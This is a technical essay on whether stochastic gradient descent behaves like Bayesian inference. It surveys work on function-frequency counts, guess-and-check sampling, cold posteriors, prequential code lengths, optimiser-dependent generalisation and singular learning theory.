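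A theorem by McAllester connects this to the evidence P(S), the share of random weights that fit the training set S. For m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the expected error of a function drawn from the posterior is at most

[ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln m + 1] / m

With m = 64 and δ = 0.05, the expected error is at most 41 per cent if one random network in a million fits the training set. If the prior had no bias, P(S) would be 2^−64 and the bound would be 89 per cent, which is useless because guessing gives an error of 50 per cent. The first term in the brackets is the code length of the training labels under the prior, up to a change of units, so the bound is good when the prior compresses the labels well.

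But the theorem covers functions drawn from the posterior, which is not how networks are trained. In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues connected the theorem to training by assuming that SGD runs long enough to reach the equilibrium of a sampler. This assumption is the same as the weight-sampling claim and has the same difficulties.

### Counting what SGD finds

Mingard and colleagues replaced the assumption with the counts behind the function-frequency claim.

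In their main test, a network learned to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and trained on 10,000 images. They defined a function as a set of labels for 100 test images. To estimate the SGD probabilities, they drew random starting weights, trained until the first pass at which all 10,000 training labels were right, and recorded the network's 100 test labels. They did this a million times.

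Estimating the posterior requires another method, because random weights would practically never fit 10,000 images. As the layers of a random network get wider, each output becomes a sum of very many small contributions, and the outputs for any list of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two images correlate. The resulting Gaussian process stands in for the network. Requiring the training outputs to equal +1 for one class and −1 for the other leaves a Gaussian distribution over the outputs for the 100 test images. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from this distribution and turned each into a function by assigning positive outputs to one class and the rest to the other. This works for a squared-error loss. With log loss they needed a further approximation, and the match was somewhat looser.

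The mean error on the test images was 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian estimate and 1.88 per cent for SGD. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian probability and 97.70 per cent of SGD's. For individual functions, the two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other.

A factor of ten is a small discrepancy compared with the range of these probabilities. The average probability of the 2^100 functions is about 10^−30, and a function that turns up even once in a million runs probably has a probability about 24 orders of magnitude higher.

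Some of the agreement follows from accuracy alone, though. There are only about 4.1 million ways to label 100 images with at most four mistakes, so any two methods with an error below 2 per cent will put most of their probability on the same 4.1 million of the 10^30 possible functions. Accuracy alone doesn't explain why both methods put 90 per cent of their probability on the same few tens of functions. The 913 functions also shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of error rates for single images. If SGD and the Gaussian process agree on which dozen images are hard, and how hard, they will therefore agree on hundreds of functions.

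The match also held for pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for Adam and three other variants of SGD. It became closer with more training data. Training settings also affected the probabilities. With Adam and log loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error on the digits from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14 per cent. Mingard and colleagues treat such effects as secondary. They think the prior explains why networks generalise at all, while tuning accounts for differences in how well they do so.

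Mingard and colleagues argue informally that SGD should reach functions in proportion to their posterior probability. A function's posterior probability is the volume of weight settings that compute it and fit the data, weighted by the prior. The probability that SGD finds the function is the volume of starting points from which training leads to it. If the first volume varies over many orders of magnitude, a function with an enormous region of solutions will probably also have an enormous region of starting points around it. Other influences on training, they argue, are too weak to change how functions rank by probability.

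By that reasoning, the match should fail when the volumes are more even, and it does. Mingard and colleagues gave random labels to 20 per cent of the training images, which weakens the bias of the posterior. SGD's error rose to 13.4 per cent, while the Gaussian process's rose only to 5.80 per cent. The functions found by both methods still held 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3 per cent of SGD's, so about three-quarters of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared in the Bayesian sample. This weakens the case for using the theory to predict how networks treat false statements, since a network trained on text with errors also has to fit some wrong answers.

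### Small test sets and infinite width

All of these counts come from test sets of 50 or 100 items with two possible answers. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed, so nobody can repeat the count with 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues checked several other small test sets and found similar agreement. They also argue that errors on different images are nearly independent, so one can estimate the highest probabilities on a large set by multiplying those from small ones. Assuming near-independence seems reasonable for unrelated images but would be a bad assumption for a set of facts in which some follow from others.

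Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks and so doesn't apply to practical ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) partly answer this objection in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They returned to the seven-input functions with a much smaller network, and the Gaussian process again closely matched the results of SGD.

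Trained networks differ from Gaussian processes in feature learning as well as width. In a Gaussian process, the architecture fixes how similar any two inputs are before training starts. A trained network can change this similarity by learning new features, for example that two very different pictures both show a wheel. Mingard, Rees and colleagues expect feature learning to be an important reason why networks outperform other methods on large datasets. Wherever a trained network clearly predicts better than its Gaussian process, SGD can't be sampling from that process's posterior. It might still be sampling from the finite network's posterior, but testing this requires working with finite networks directly.

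### Guess and check

The most direct way to do that is to leave out the gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a procedure they call guess and check, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, checks whether the network gets all the training examples right, and draws again if it doesn't. The accepted networks are by definition samples from the posterior, obtained without using a Gaussian process.

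With two classes and no bias, guess and check needs an average of 65,536 draws to find a random network that fits 16 examples, and 4.3 billion to find one that fits 32. Chiang and colleagues therefore used only 2 to 32 training images, from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and a small image-recognition network, LeNet, with a little over 10,000 weights. This network is still very large for so few examples, and they showed that it could get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks that guess and check accepted had test accuracy close to that of networks trained with SGD.

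Chiang and colleagues concluded that the good solutions take up most of the room in weight space, an idea they call the volume hypothesis. Networks found by guessing came close to SGD only when compared with SGD networks of similar training loss, measured after rescaling the weights to a standard size. Without this matching, SGD did much better, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses. For larger training sets, they used other methods without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time. These generalised about as well as SGD, but Chiang and colleagues grant that this doesn't directly test the volume hypothesis, since such methods don't sample at random.

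Peleg and Hein traced much of the match between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights lay between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD reached 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guess and check reached 82.8 per cent. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3 per cent.

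Guess and check gave similar results with both. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying all the weights of a layer by ten makes the outputs larger but doesn't change which is largest, so the network's answers and the prior over functions stay the same. SGD does depend on the scale. Very large weights give very large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the training answers are right. The slopes then nearly vanish and training almost stops. On this account, Chiang and colleagues had compared random networks with networks that had barely begun to train.

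The three accuracies roughly show how much each part contributes. Guessing the digit would score about 50 per cent. The architecture alone raises that to 82.8, and properly initialized SGD raises it to 96.3, which cuts the remaining errors by a factor of more than four. Differences in loss don't explain the gap between SGD and the random networks. When Peleg and Hein stopped properly initialized SGD after a single pass, its losses were comparable to those of the random networks, and at equal loss it was still more accurate. So the networks SGD prefers occupy only a small volume of the set that fits these 16 images.

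The function-frequency claim is therefore false for small training sets and normal starting weights. This doesn't contradict the counts on MNIST, which used 10,000 training images, and Mingard and colleagues had already seen the match weaken as the training set shrank. But it means the prior explains only part of SGD's preference among functions, and the unexplained part can be large when many different functions fit the data.

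Peleg and Hein also varied the network's width and depth. Extra width improved SGD but left random networks mostly unaffected, so the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. The earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues had suggested the opposite, which Peleg and Hein attribute to its method of rescaling the weights, which isn't comparable between networks of different width. Extra depth harmed both methods about equally, which suggests that the harm comes from the architecture.

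*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies guess and check in matrix factorisation, where the network is a product of matrices used to fill in the missing entries of a table. It proves that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider and better as more of them are multiplied together. The result on width fits the view that wide networks need gradient descent, but the result on depth is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in image classifiers, so the effect of depth seems to vary between settings.

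*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proved a guarantee for ordinary ReLU networks of width W and depth D, with weights restricted to a fixed range and drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could reproduce the true rule, the error is with high probability at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. A network with W = 1,000 and D = 10 has about 10 million weights, but if a network with w = 10 and d = 3 could reproduce the rule, wdWD is only 300,000. The reason is again volume, since a small network fits inside the large one in a vast number of ways because many of the weights it doesn't need can take almost any value. The guarantee still holds when some training labels are wrong, but it weakens with each wrong label.

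"Simple" in this theorem means "computable by a small network", a measure one can state before training. The theorem doesn't show that SGD behaves like the random draw, and Peleg and Hein's experiment suggests that SGD can do considerably better.

### Architecture and the size of the weights

If the prior comes from the architecture, changing the architecture should change it. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested many architectures with random weights. They evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern. Their main measure was frequency, which is low when the pattern varies smoothly across the grid and high when it changes sharply from point to point. Measures based on polynomials and on compression gave closely related results.

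With ReLU units, virtually every random network computed a simple function, at any depth and any size of weights. With the smooth S-shaped tanh function, or with sine waves, complexity rose steeply as the network got deeper or the weights got larger. Layer normalisation and residual connections, both common components, reduced complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard range, removed the dependence on the size of the weights. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal values with each other, as the attention layers of language models do, raised complexity. Width made no difference, which matches what Peleg and Hein found for random networks.

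Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between frequencies. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data. So gradient descent doesn't give every network a preference for simple functions. Teney and colleagues suggest that engineers settled on components like ReLU partly because these happen to favour simple functions. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also get this preference from their components, and with random weights they produce sequences of low complexity. But when the function to be learned is complex, as in modular arithmetic, an architecture that favours complex functions can do better.

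Mingard, Rees and colleagues experimented with tanh networks, which are sensitive to σ, the standard deviation of their random weights. They varied only σ and kept the architecture fixed, with ten layers of 40 units and seven binary inputs. At σ = 1 the prior was much like that of a ReLU network. At σ = 8 the preference for simple functions was weaker, and after training the network made many more errors on simple targets. Both versions did badly on very complex targets.

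Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times as probable as the average function. That preference isn't enough to make a random network simple, because there are so many more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity, which is roughly what happened at σ = 1. If the probability falls only as 2^−0.8K, the total at each level grows as 2^0.2K, so all the functions of complexity 120 together are about a million times as probable as all those of complexity 20. Each simple function is still far more probable than each complex one, but a random network will almost certainly compute a complex function. A steep curve of P(f) against complexity is therefore weak evidence of a useful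 bias, since the slope has to be close to the one that cancels the growth in the number of functions.

This gave Mingard, Rees and colleagues a way to predict the outcome of training. A function that errs on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.1 and m = 64, that is about 1 in 850. They multiplied this factor, averaged over the five most accurate functions they had at each level of complexity, by the total prior probability of that level:

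P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε)^m

The result is a predicted distribution of complexity among trained networks. It captured the main trends in 1,000 training runs for several targets and training-set sizes, at both σ = 1 and σ = 8. Unlike the comparison on MNIST, this test changed the prior and checked whether the complexity of the trained networks changed as predicted.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, too, larger starting weights and more layers made tanh networks generalise worse and made random networks of the same kind compute more complex functions. The cause is less certain here than in the Boolean system. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, larger starting weights harmed SGD even though the prior over functions stayed exactly the same, so the worse results on images could come from the prior, poorer training or both. A quantitative prediction can separate these two causes in the Boolean system, but the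 image networks are too large for the calculation.

Language models are larger still. Mingard, Rees and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from preferences that the optimiser adds to those of the random network, and they don't claim that the prior explains these models.

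## 2020 to 2026: Where trained networks and exact Bayesian inference part

On small tasks with plenty of training data, SGD finds each function with about the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to it. From 2020 on, researchers also ran Bayesian inference on larger networks, which took a great deal of compute, and compared its predictions with those of networks trained in the ordinary way. If SGD generalises well because it approximates the posterior, predictions from the posterior should be at least as accurate as those from SGD.

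### Sharpened posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested this on two networks. One was a ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers, which learned from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The other sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They drew weights from the posterior with a refined version of the Langevin method, which is SGD plus added noise of a known size, and averaged the predictions of the sampled networks. An image run went through the data 1,500 times and yielded 27 networks. They also varied the temperature T of the posterior:

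p_T(θ | D) ∝ [P(D | θ) × p(θ)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. At T = 0.1, if Bayes' rule makes one setting of the weights twice as probable as another, that setting becomes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as probable. This is roughly the effect of having each photograph appear ten times in the data.

At T = 1 the sampled networks together labelled 88.2 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 92.22 per cent for a single network trained with SGD. Below T = 0.1 accuracy and log loss improved markedly, and even at T = 10^−4 the sampled networks did better than SGD. For the film reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement at temperatures below 1 is called the cold posterior effect. Ordinary training also ends at a low temperature. SGD's temperature is proportional to its learning rate, which fell by a factor of 2,000 before the end of the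 SGD run on photographs.

If the prior and the likelihood are right, sharpening the posterior cannot improve the expected log loss of exact Bayesian inference. So where sharpening helped, either the sampling was inaccurate, or the prior or the likelihood was wrong.

Wenzel and colleagues found little wrong with the sampling. On a small artificial problem, they took the labels from a network with random weights, which made the prior and likelihood correct by construction. Their sampler did best at T = 1, and its results agreed with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method with an extra step that corrects for simulation errors. On the photographs, cold posteriors did better than T = 1 at every batch size from 32 to 256. They estimated that averaging infinitely many networks instead of 27 would lower the log loss at T = 1 only from about 0.36 to 0.34, which is still worse than the cold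 posteriors. They also interrupted an SGD run, let the sampler move the weights for 500 passes, and switched back. SGD recovered its original accuracy, so the sampler had not moved the network to a region where SGD could no longer find a good solution.

The prior, which gave every weight a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, looked worse. When they drew ResNet-20s from it, each network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every photograph. Such networks compute very simple functions, but that simplicity does not help distinguish cats from trucks. However, changing the width of the Gaussian did not remove the cold posterior effect, which grew as they made a simpler network deeper or wider.

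### Near-exact sampling

Two doubts remained because the sampler was approximate and the photographs had been randomly flipped and cropped during training, which makes the likelihood hard to define. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, removed both by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a ResNet-20 with 40,960 unaltered photographs. The method simulates a particle moving over the posterior, here for about 70,000 gradient computations at a time, and then accepts or rejects the point where the particle ends up. The run used 512 specialised processors, took as much computation as 60 million passes of SGD, and produced 720 networks.

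Nobody can prove that such a sampler has covered the whole posterior. The three separate runs differed in some weights but made nearly the same predictions on most test images.

The table compares near-exact sampling with methods that need less computation. "Agreement" is the share of test images on which a method chose the same class as near-exact sampling. The first row instead compares one of the three sampling runs with the other two. The corrupted photographs are the usual test images with 16 kinds of damage, such as added noise.

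| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Agreement, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact sampling | 89.64 | 94.01 | 70.91 | 86.00 |
| One SGD network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 71.04 | 72.01 |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.49 | 91.52 | 76.99 | 79.29 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.32 | 91.54 | 78.80 | 77.99 |

On ordinary photographs, the posterior at T = 1 now beat SGD by six points. SGD scored far below the 92 per cent in the earlier experiment, mainly because it had no flipped and cropped copies of the photographs to learn from. The posterior at T = 1 also did well on the film reviews, where it was better in both accuracy and log loss than at every other temperature Izmailov and colleagues tried.

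They reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without the random flips and crops to find out why it had given the opposite result. With the flips and crops, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.46 to 91.12 per cent. Without them, the same change lowered accuracy from 86.93 to 85.20 per cent. A plausible reason is that a photograph and its altered copies together contain more evidence than the photograph alone, so a likelihood that counts each photograph once gives the data too little weight. Wenzel and colleagues had considered this and concluded from their own theory that the dataset size should not be adjusted for such copies. They called their own run without alterations "slightly inconclusive" because the cold posterior had slightly higher accuracy (87.8 against 87.1 per cent) but about the same log loss.

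Besides alterations, the careful selection of images may contribute to the cold posterior effect, as Laurence Aitchison suggested in 2020. If one person would give an image a certain label with probability p, and a dataset keeps only images that, say, three people independently labeled the same way, the probability of a kept label is nearer p³ than p, so the right likelihood is sharper than the standard one. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation, augmentation or the prior alone. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that selection explains only part of it. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a cold posterior effect always implies underfitting, so cooling will not help if the ordinary posterior does not underfit.

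So the effect makes the Bayesian account of SGD less definite, though it doesn't refute it. Anyone who says SGD approximates "the posterior" has to say how much each example counts, and with the usual training tricks, the posterior that predicts about as well as SGD is much sharper than the textbook one.

### Many SGD runs, and shifted data

The function-frequency claim is about many training runs, so the relevant row of the table is the average of 50 SGD networks. That average agrees with near-exact sampling on 91.5 per cent of ordinary test images, as closely as a method designed to sample from the posterior does. The sampler agrees with itself only slightly more often, on 94 per cent. This is good support for the claim as an approximation, but it isn't an exact test, because Izmailov and colleagues chose the width of the prior for its accuracy instead of matching it to the distribution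 of SGD's starting weights.

The choice of prior mattered little. The sampled networks beat SGD over a wide range of prior widths, and their accuracy on the film reviews was between 86.3 and 86.9 per cent with three differently shaped priors. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture shapes the prior over functions far more than the distribution of the weights does, which fits the experiments on random networks.

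Trained networks resemble exact Bayesian inference much less on corrupted photographs. The average of SGD networks was six percentage points more accurate than near-exact sampling, and the two agreed on only 79 per cent of images. A single SGD network did as well as the average of hundreds of posterior samples.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the individual samples, which are each worse than an SGD network because most of the posterior's volume lies some way above the lowest loss. Averaging the samples makes up for this on ordinary images but not on damaged ones. In a smaller test on digits with heavy noise, a single SGD network was right about 60 per cent of the time and a single posterior sample about 20 per cent. Cooling the posterior to T = 10^−3 removed this difference.

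A pixel that is black in every training image shows how this might happen. The weights attached to it never affect the loss, so the posterior leaves them as random as they were under the prior. SGD with a penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero. The two resulting networks behave identically while the pixel stays black, but if noise lights it up, the random weights disturb the output of the network sampled from the posterior.

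### Adding up the losses before training

Bayesian model selection compares models by their evidence, and for a large network nobody can compute the evidence directly. There is a way to approach it through a network's losses on examples that it has not yet trained on. Write y1 to yn for the labels, and take the inputs as known. By the chain rule of probability,

P(y1, …, yn) = P(y1) × P(y2 | y1) × … × P(yn | y1, …, yn−1)

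For an exact Bayesian, each factor is a prediction. Let Z_i be the evidence for the first i labels, with Z_0 = 1. Averaging the probability of label i over the posterior from the earlier labels gives Z_i / Z_(i−1). When we multiply these ratios, everything cancels except Z_n, the evidence for the whole dataset. Taking logarithms,

−log2 P(y1, …, yn) = loss on y1 + loss on y2 + … + loss on yn

where the Bayesian predicts each label before learning from it. This sum is the length of a prequential code.

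Suppose a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally probable beforehand, lands heads four times. The Bayesian gives successive heads the probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Their product is 1/5, which is also the average of p⁴ over all biases p from 0 to 1. The losses are 1, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 bits, or 2.32 bits in total. Assuming a fair coin would give a loss of 4 bits. Knowing that the coin had two heads would give no loss, so the 2.32 bits come from not knowing the bias in advance.

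A neural network can do the same with SGD in place of Bayes' rule. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* compares the resulting code with other codes for sending the training labels to someone who already has the images.

| Code | MNIST labels (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally probable classes | 199 | 166 |
| Trained weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
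| Noisy weights | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The prequential code needs 0.07 bits per MNIST label, against 3.3 bits without a model. The third row is Hinton and van Camp's scheme. Its code length would equal the negative log evidence if the noise on the weights followed the exact posterior, and is otherwise greater. Although this scheme is more explicitly Bayesian, on these tasks it chose small networks with poor accuracy (66.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 93.3 for the prequential code).

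The 4.1 kilobits are a valid code length but not the network's log evidence. The chain rule holds for the prequential code too, but its predictions come from SGD. Without the exact posterior, nobody knows whether the evidence is higher or lower than this code length implies.

We can also distinguish axioms from derived facts by the loss on each fact when it first appears. A birthday is an axiom, so its loss is still the full 8.5 bits however long the predictor has been learning. The fact that Carol is Alice's grandmother can be derived, so its loss is high if it first appears early in training but should be almost zero if it first appears after the network has learned the two parent facts and the rule.

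### Training speed, evidence and generalisation

A model that learns quickly soon predicts well, so its losses add up slowly. Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, used these summed losses to estimate the evidence. They predicted with single samples from the posterior instead of the full average, which biases the estimate downward. In the coin example, the expected loss on the first toss is 1 bit if we average over all biases before predicting, but 1.44 bits if we predict with one bias picked at random. For linear models and infinitely wide networks, their estimates ranked models much as the evidence did. They found encouraging but weaker support in ordinary networks trained with SGD.

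They also showed that, under certain conditions, a regression trained to combine the predictions of several linear models gives more weight to the models with higher Bayesian evidence. Gradient descent might similarly strengthen whichever part of a single network learns fastest. That would be a mechanism for Bayesian model selection within one training run that doesn't need gradient noise, but the support for it in deep networks is only suggestive.

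Lotfi and colleagues warned in 2022 that the evidence can rank models differently than accuracy on new data does. By the chain rule, the evidence includes the losses from the beginning of training, when a model has learned from almost no data, and these losses are a poor guide to how well it will predict after training.

Suppose model A loses 100 bits in total on the first 100 examples and 0.10 bits on each one after that, while model B loses 20 bits on the first 100 and 0.11 bits on each one after. After 5,000 examples, A has lost 590 bits and B 559. The evidence favours B by 2^31, or about two billion, to one, although A is the better predictor from now on. A's total falls below B's only after 8,100 examples. Lotfi and colleagues proposed leaving out the early terms, so that the score measures how well a model predicts the rest of the data after it has seen some. They found that this conditional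 evidence tracked generalisation better than the full evidence did.

The hypothesis that SGD tends to select the model with the most evidence is therefore different from the hypothesis that it tends to select the model that generalises best. Good test accuracy is not enough to support the first hypothesis.

Yang and colleagues asked whether compression implies generalisation. They measured a network's regret, which is its prequential code length minus the finished network's loss on the same labels. In the coin example, the finished model gives heads a probability of 1, so its loss is zero and the regret is the whole 2.32 bits. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. The only other measure in their comparison based purely on the weights, an estimate of the information they contain about the training set, had a correlation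 of 0.25.

The high correlation is partly to be expected, because the regret is largely made up of past test losses. The network predicts each block of labels in the prequential code before training on it. The blocks also grow as training proceeds, so the latest losses count most. A network that did badly on the last large block of unseen photographs will probably do badly on the test photographs too.

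Their theorem goes further, stating that the expected regret is at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights, under a code that gives short codewords to weights the training procedure often produces from the given inputs. The code depends on which weights training tends to produce, so it is not a simplicity prior fixed in advance. The theorem also requires a condition that Yang and colleagues could not check directly. This condition fails under strong memorisation, when the weights nearly determine the training labels, so the theorem may not apply to a network that stores many isolated facts.

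The resulting guarantee about test error is very loose. For 95 per cent confidence, the version for ordinary randomised training multiplies the regret by 40. If the regret is about 45,000 bits, as the prequential code for CIFAR-10 suggests, the result is 36 bits per photograph, whereas stating a photograph's label takes 3.3 bits. The experiments used only image classifiers, so it is an open question whether the correlation holds for language models.

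### One pass through the data

Image classifiers train on each photograph hundreds of times, while language models often train on each document about once during pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to predict text. In *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, Aitchison (2024) argues that training about once on each document removes much of the reason for Bayesian methods.

The quantity that matters is the true expected loss, the average over everything the source of the data might produce:

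L(w) = E[−log Q_w(y | x)]

where Q_w(y | x) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the answer y. When an example is new, the current weights do not depend on it. Its loss is then an unbiased estimate of L(w), and its gradient an unbiased estimate of the gradient of L(w). SGD is therefore descending the test loss itself. On a second pass this no longer holds. If the network has already stored Alice's birthday, its loss on that birthday is lower than its loss on birthdays in general, and further training pushes it towards certainty about the examples it happened to see.

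In Aitchison's derivation, Bayesian averaging minimises the same expected loss, averaged over whatever the finite data leave uncertain. Its main practical benefit is to prevent overfitting and overconfidence, so if single-pass training doesn't overfit, a posterior has little left to correct. Aitchison offers no experiments, but points out that the pretrained GPT-4 gave well-calibrated probabilities for the next token.

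The argument is sound about overfitting but less informative about how much a network learns from each example. An exact Bayesian who trusts a source needs to read a birthday only once. SGD takes one small step after that reading, which may barely reduce the network's uncertainty. The argument also assumes fresh samples, but a large collection of text repeats popular facts in thousands of documents, so a single pass trains the network on those facts many times.

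Training for a single pass also changes what a Bayesian theory of SGD has to explain. The function-frequency claim describes which function training finds among those that fit every training example, but a language model is far from fitting every example after one pass. Its total training loss is a prequential code length, because the network predicts each batch before learning from it. That total depends on how soon the network learns each regularity, and the order of learning depends on the optimiser.

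### What gradient descent learns first

The simplest case is a network with two layers and no nonlinear units, so that it multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. The relation it has to learn splits into independent components of different strengths s (the singular values of a matrix that relates inputs to outputs). For one component, let the two layers contribute weights u and v, so that the network's version of the component has strength a = uv. The loss is ½(s − a)², and if u and v start out equal, gradient descent in small steps gives

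da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a component's learned strength a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the component's final strength s. For example, if two components with final strengths 10 and 1 both start at 0.001, the strong one is half learned at time 0.46 and the weak one at time 3.45. At time 1 the strong component is fully learned, while the weak one has reached less than 1 per cent of its final strength. The network therefore passes through a series of simple approximations, each with one more component than the last.

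Muon, a newer optimiser, works differently. Its users include the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4. Muon treats the gradient for each layer as a matrix, splits it into components, and sets the strength of every component to 1 before taking the step. Under an idealised version of this rule, u and v grow at a constant speed whatever s is. Starting near zero, a = t² until the component is complete, which takes a time of √s. Both components in the example now have strength 1 at time 1, so the weak one is finished and the strong one has reached a tenth of its final value. (The units of time differ between the two optimisers, so only the order is comparable.)

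Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, set out this theory, extended it to a simplified form of attention, and tested its consequences for generalisation. In one task, a linear network translated four numbers into four output patterns, with seven input formats and seven output formats. The training data contained only some of the format pairings. Networks trained with SGD learned a single shared representation and handled the missing pairings correctly. Networks trained with the simplified version of Muon also fitted the training data perfectly, but they memorised each pairing and failed on the missing ones.

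A small transformer showed the same difference when it was trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon, it did poorly on this new step size.

Learning the strongest component first isn't always an advantage. In another test, each image of a digit also had one bright pixel whose position showed which digit it was. When the pixel was dim, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, and its best accuracy on digits without the pixel was higher. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

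All these experiments are small. Dragutinović and colleagues did not test large language models, and they note that nobody yet knows how to train them with plain SGD, because training becomes unstable. The results may therefore matter more for theory than for the practical choice between SGD and Muon.

Differences between optimisers are a serious problem for a theory that attributes a network's preference for some functions over others entirely to the prior. The prior over functions depends on the architecture and the distribution of random weights, and the likelihood depends on the data, so the posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser. If two optimisers start from the same distribution of weights, fit the same data perfectly and still generalise differently, they can't both be sampling from that posterior. Mingard and colleagues found that several optimisers roughly match it on small image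 tasks, but there the prior favours some functions so overwhelmingly that the choice of optimiser matters little. In the pairing task, a shared rule and a set of memorised pairings both fit the data perfectly, and which one the network learned depended on the optimiser.

One could save the theory by redefining the prior as the probability that a given optimiser reaches each function. Sampling random weights would then no longer be enough to compute the prior, and anyone predicting which facts a network derives from a rule would have to specify the optimiser as well as the data and the architecture.

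## 2022 to 2026: Singular learning theory and its link to gradient descent

The Oxford researchers drew random weights to estimate how much of weight space each function takes up, a method that works only for small problems. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, provides a way to calculate this volume from the shape of the loss around a solution. From 2022 on, researchers applied the theory to neural networks and asked whether SGD tends to find the solutions that have high posterior probability.

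### Valleys that cross

If a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the right output is always zero, its loss is proportional to a²b². The loss is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form two lines that cross at the origin. The network computes the same function at every point on these lines.

The usual formulas for the Occam factor and the temperature of SGD fail here because they assume the loss is shaped like a quadratic bowl. The curvature is zero along each line, and zero in every direction at the crossing, so the formulas give an infinite width. Large networks have many flat directions like these. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the network's output. Statisticians call such models singular.

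Watanabe's theory measures volume instead of curvature. Let V(ε) be the share of weight space where the loss is within ε of the lowest possible value (ε is a permitted error here, not a learning rate). As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is the multiplicity, which makes a smaller correction. For a bowl in d dimensions, the permitted region has a radius proportional to √ε and a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. For a²b², λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The table compares the two shapes for weights between −1 and 1.

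| Permitted loss ε | Share of settings, loss a² + b² (%) | Share of settings, loss a²b² (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079 | 5.6 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079 | 0.79 |

Each row lowers the permitted loss by a factor of 100. The region within that limit shrinks by the same factor for the bowl, but by a factor of only six or seven for the crossing valleys.

Nobody can calculate λ by hand for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained solution with the Langevin method and measuring how far the loss rises on average. The result is the local learning coefficient, which describes one solution and its surroundings.

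### The free energy formula

The free energy F is minus the natural logarithm of the evidence. Watanabe proved that for a large number of examples n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss per example of the best weights. The second term follows from the volume law. If a setting's loss is more than 1/n above the best, n examples reduce its relative probability by a factor of more than e. The settings that survive therefore fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. In bits, each doubling of the data adds λ to the cost. The same λ governs prediction, because the expected error of the posterior average, beyond what is unavoidable, is about λ/n.

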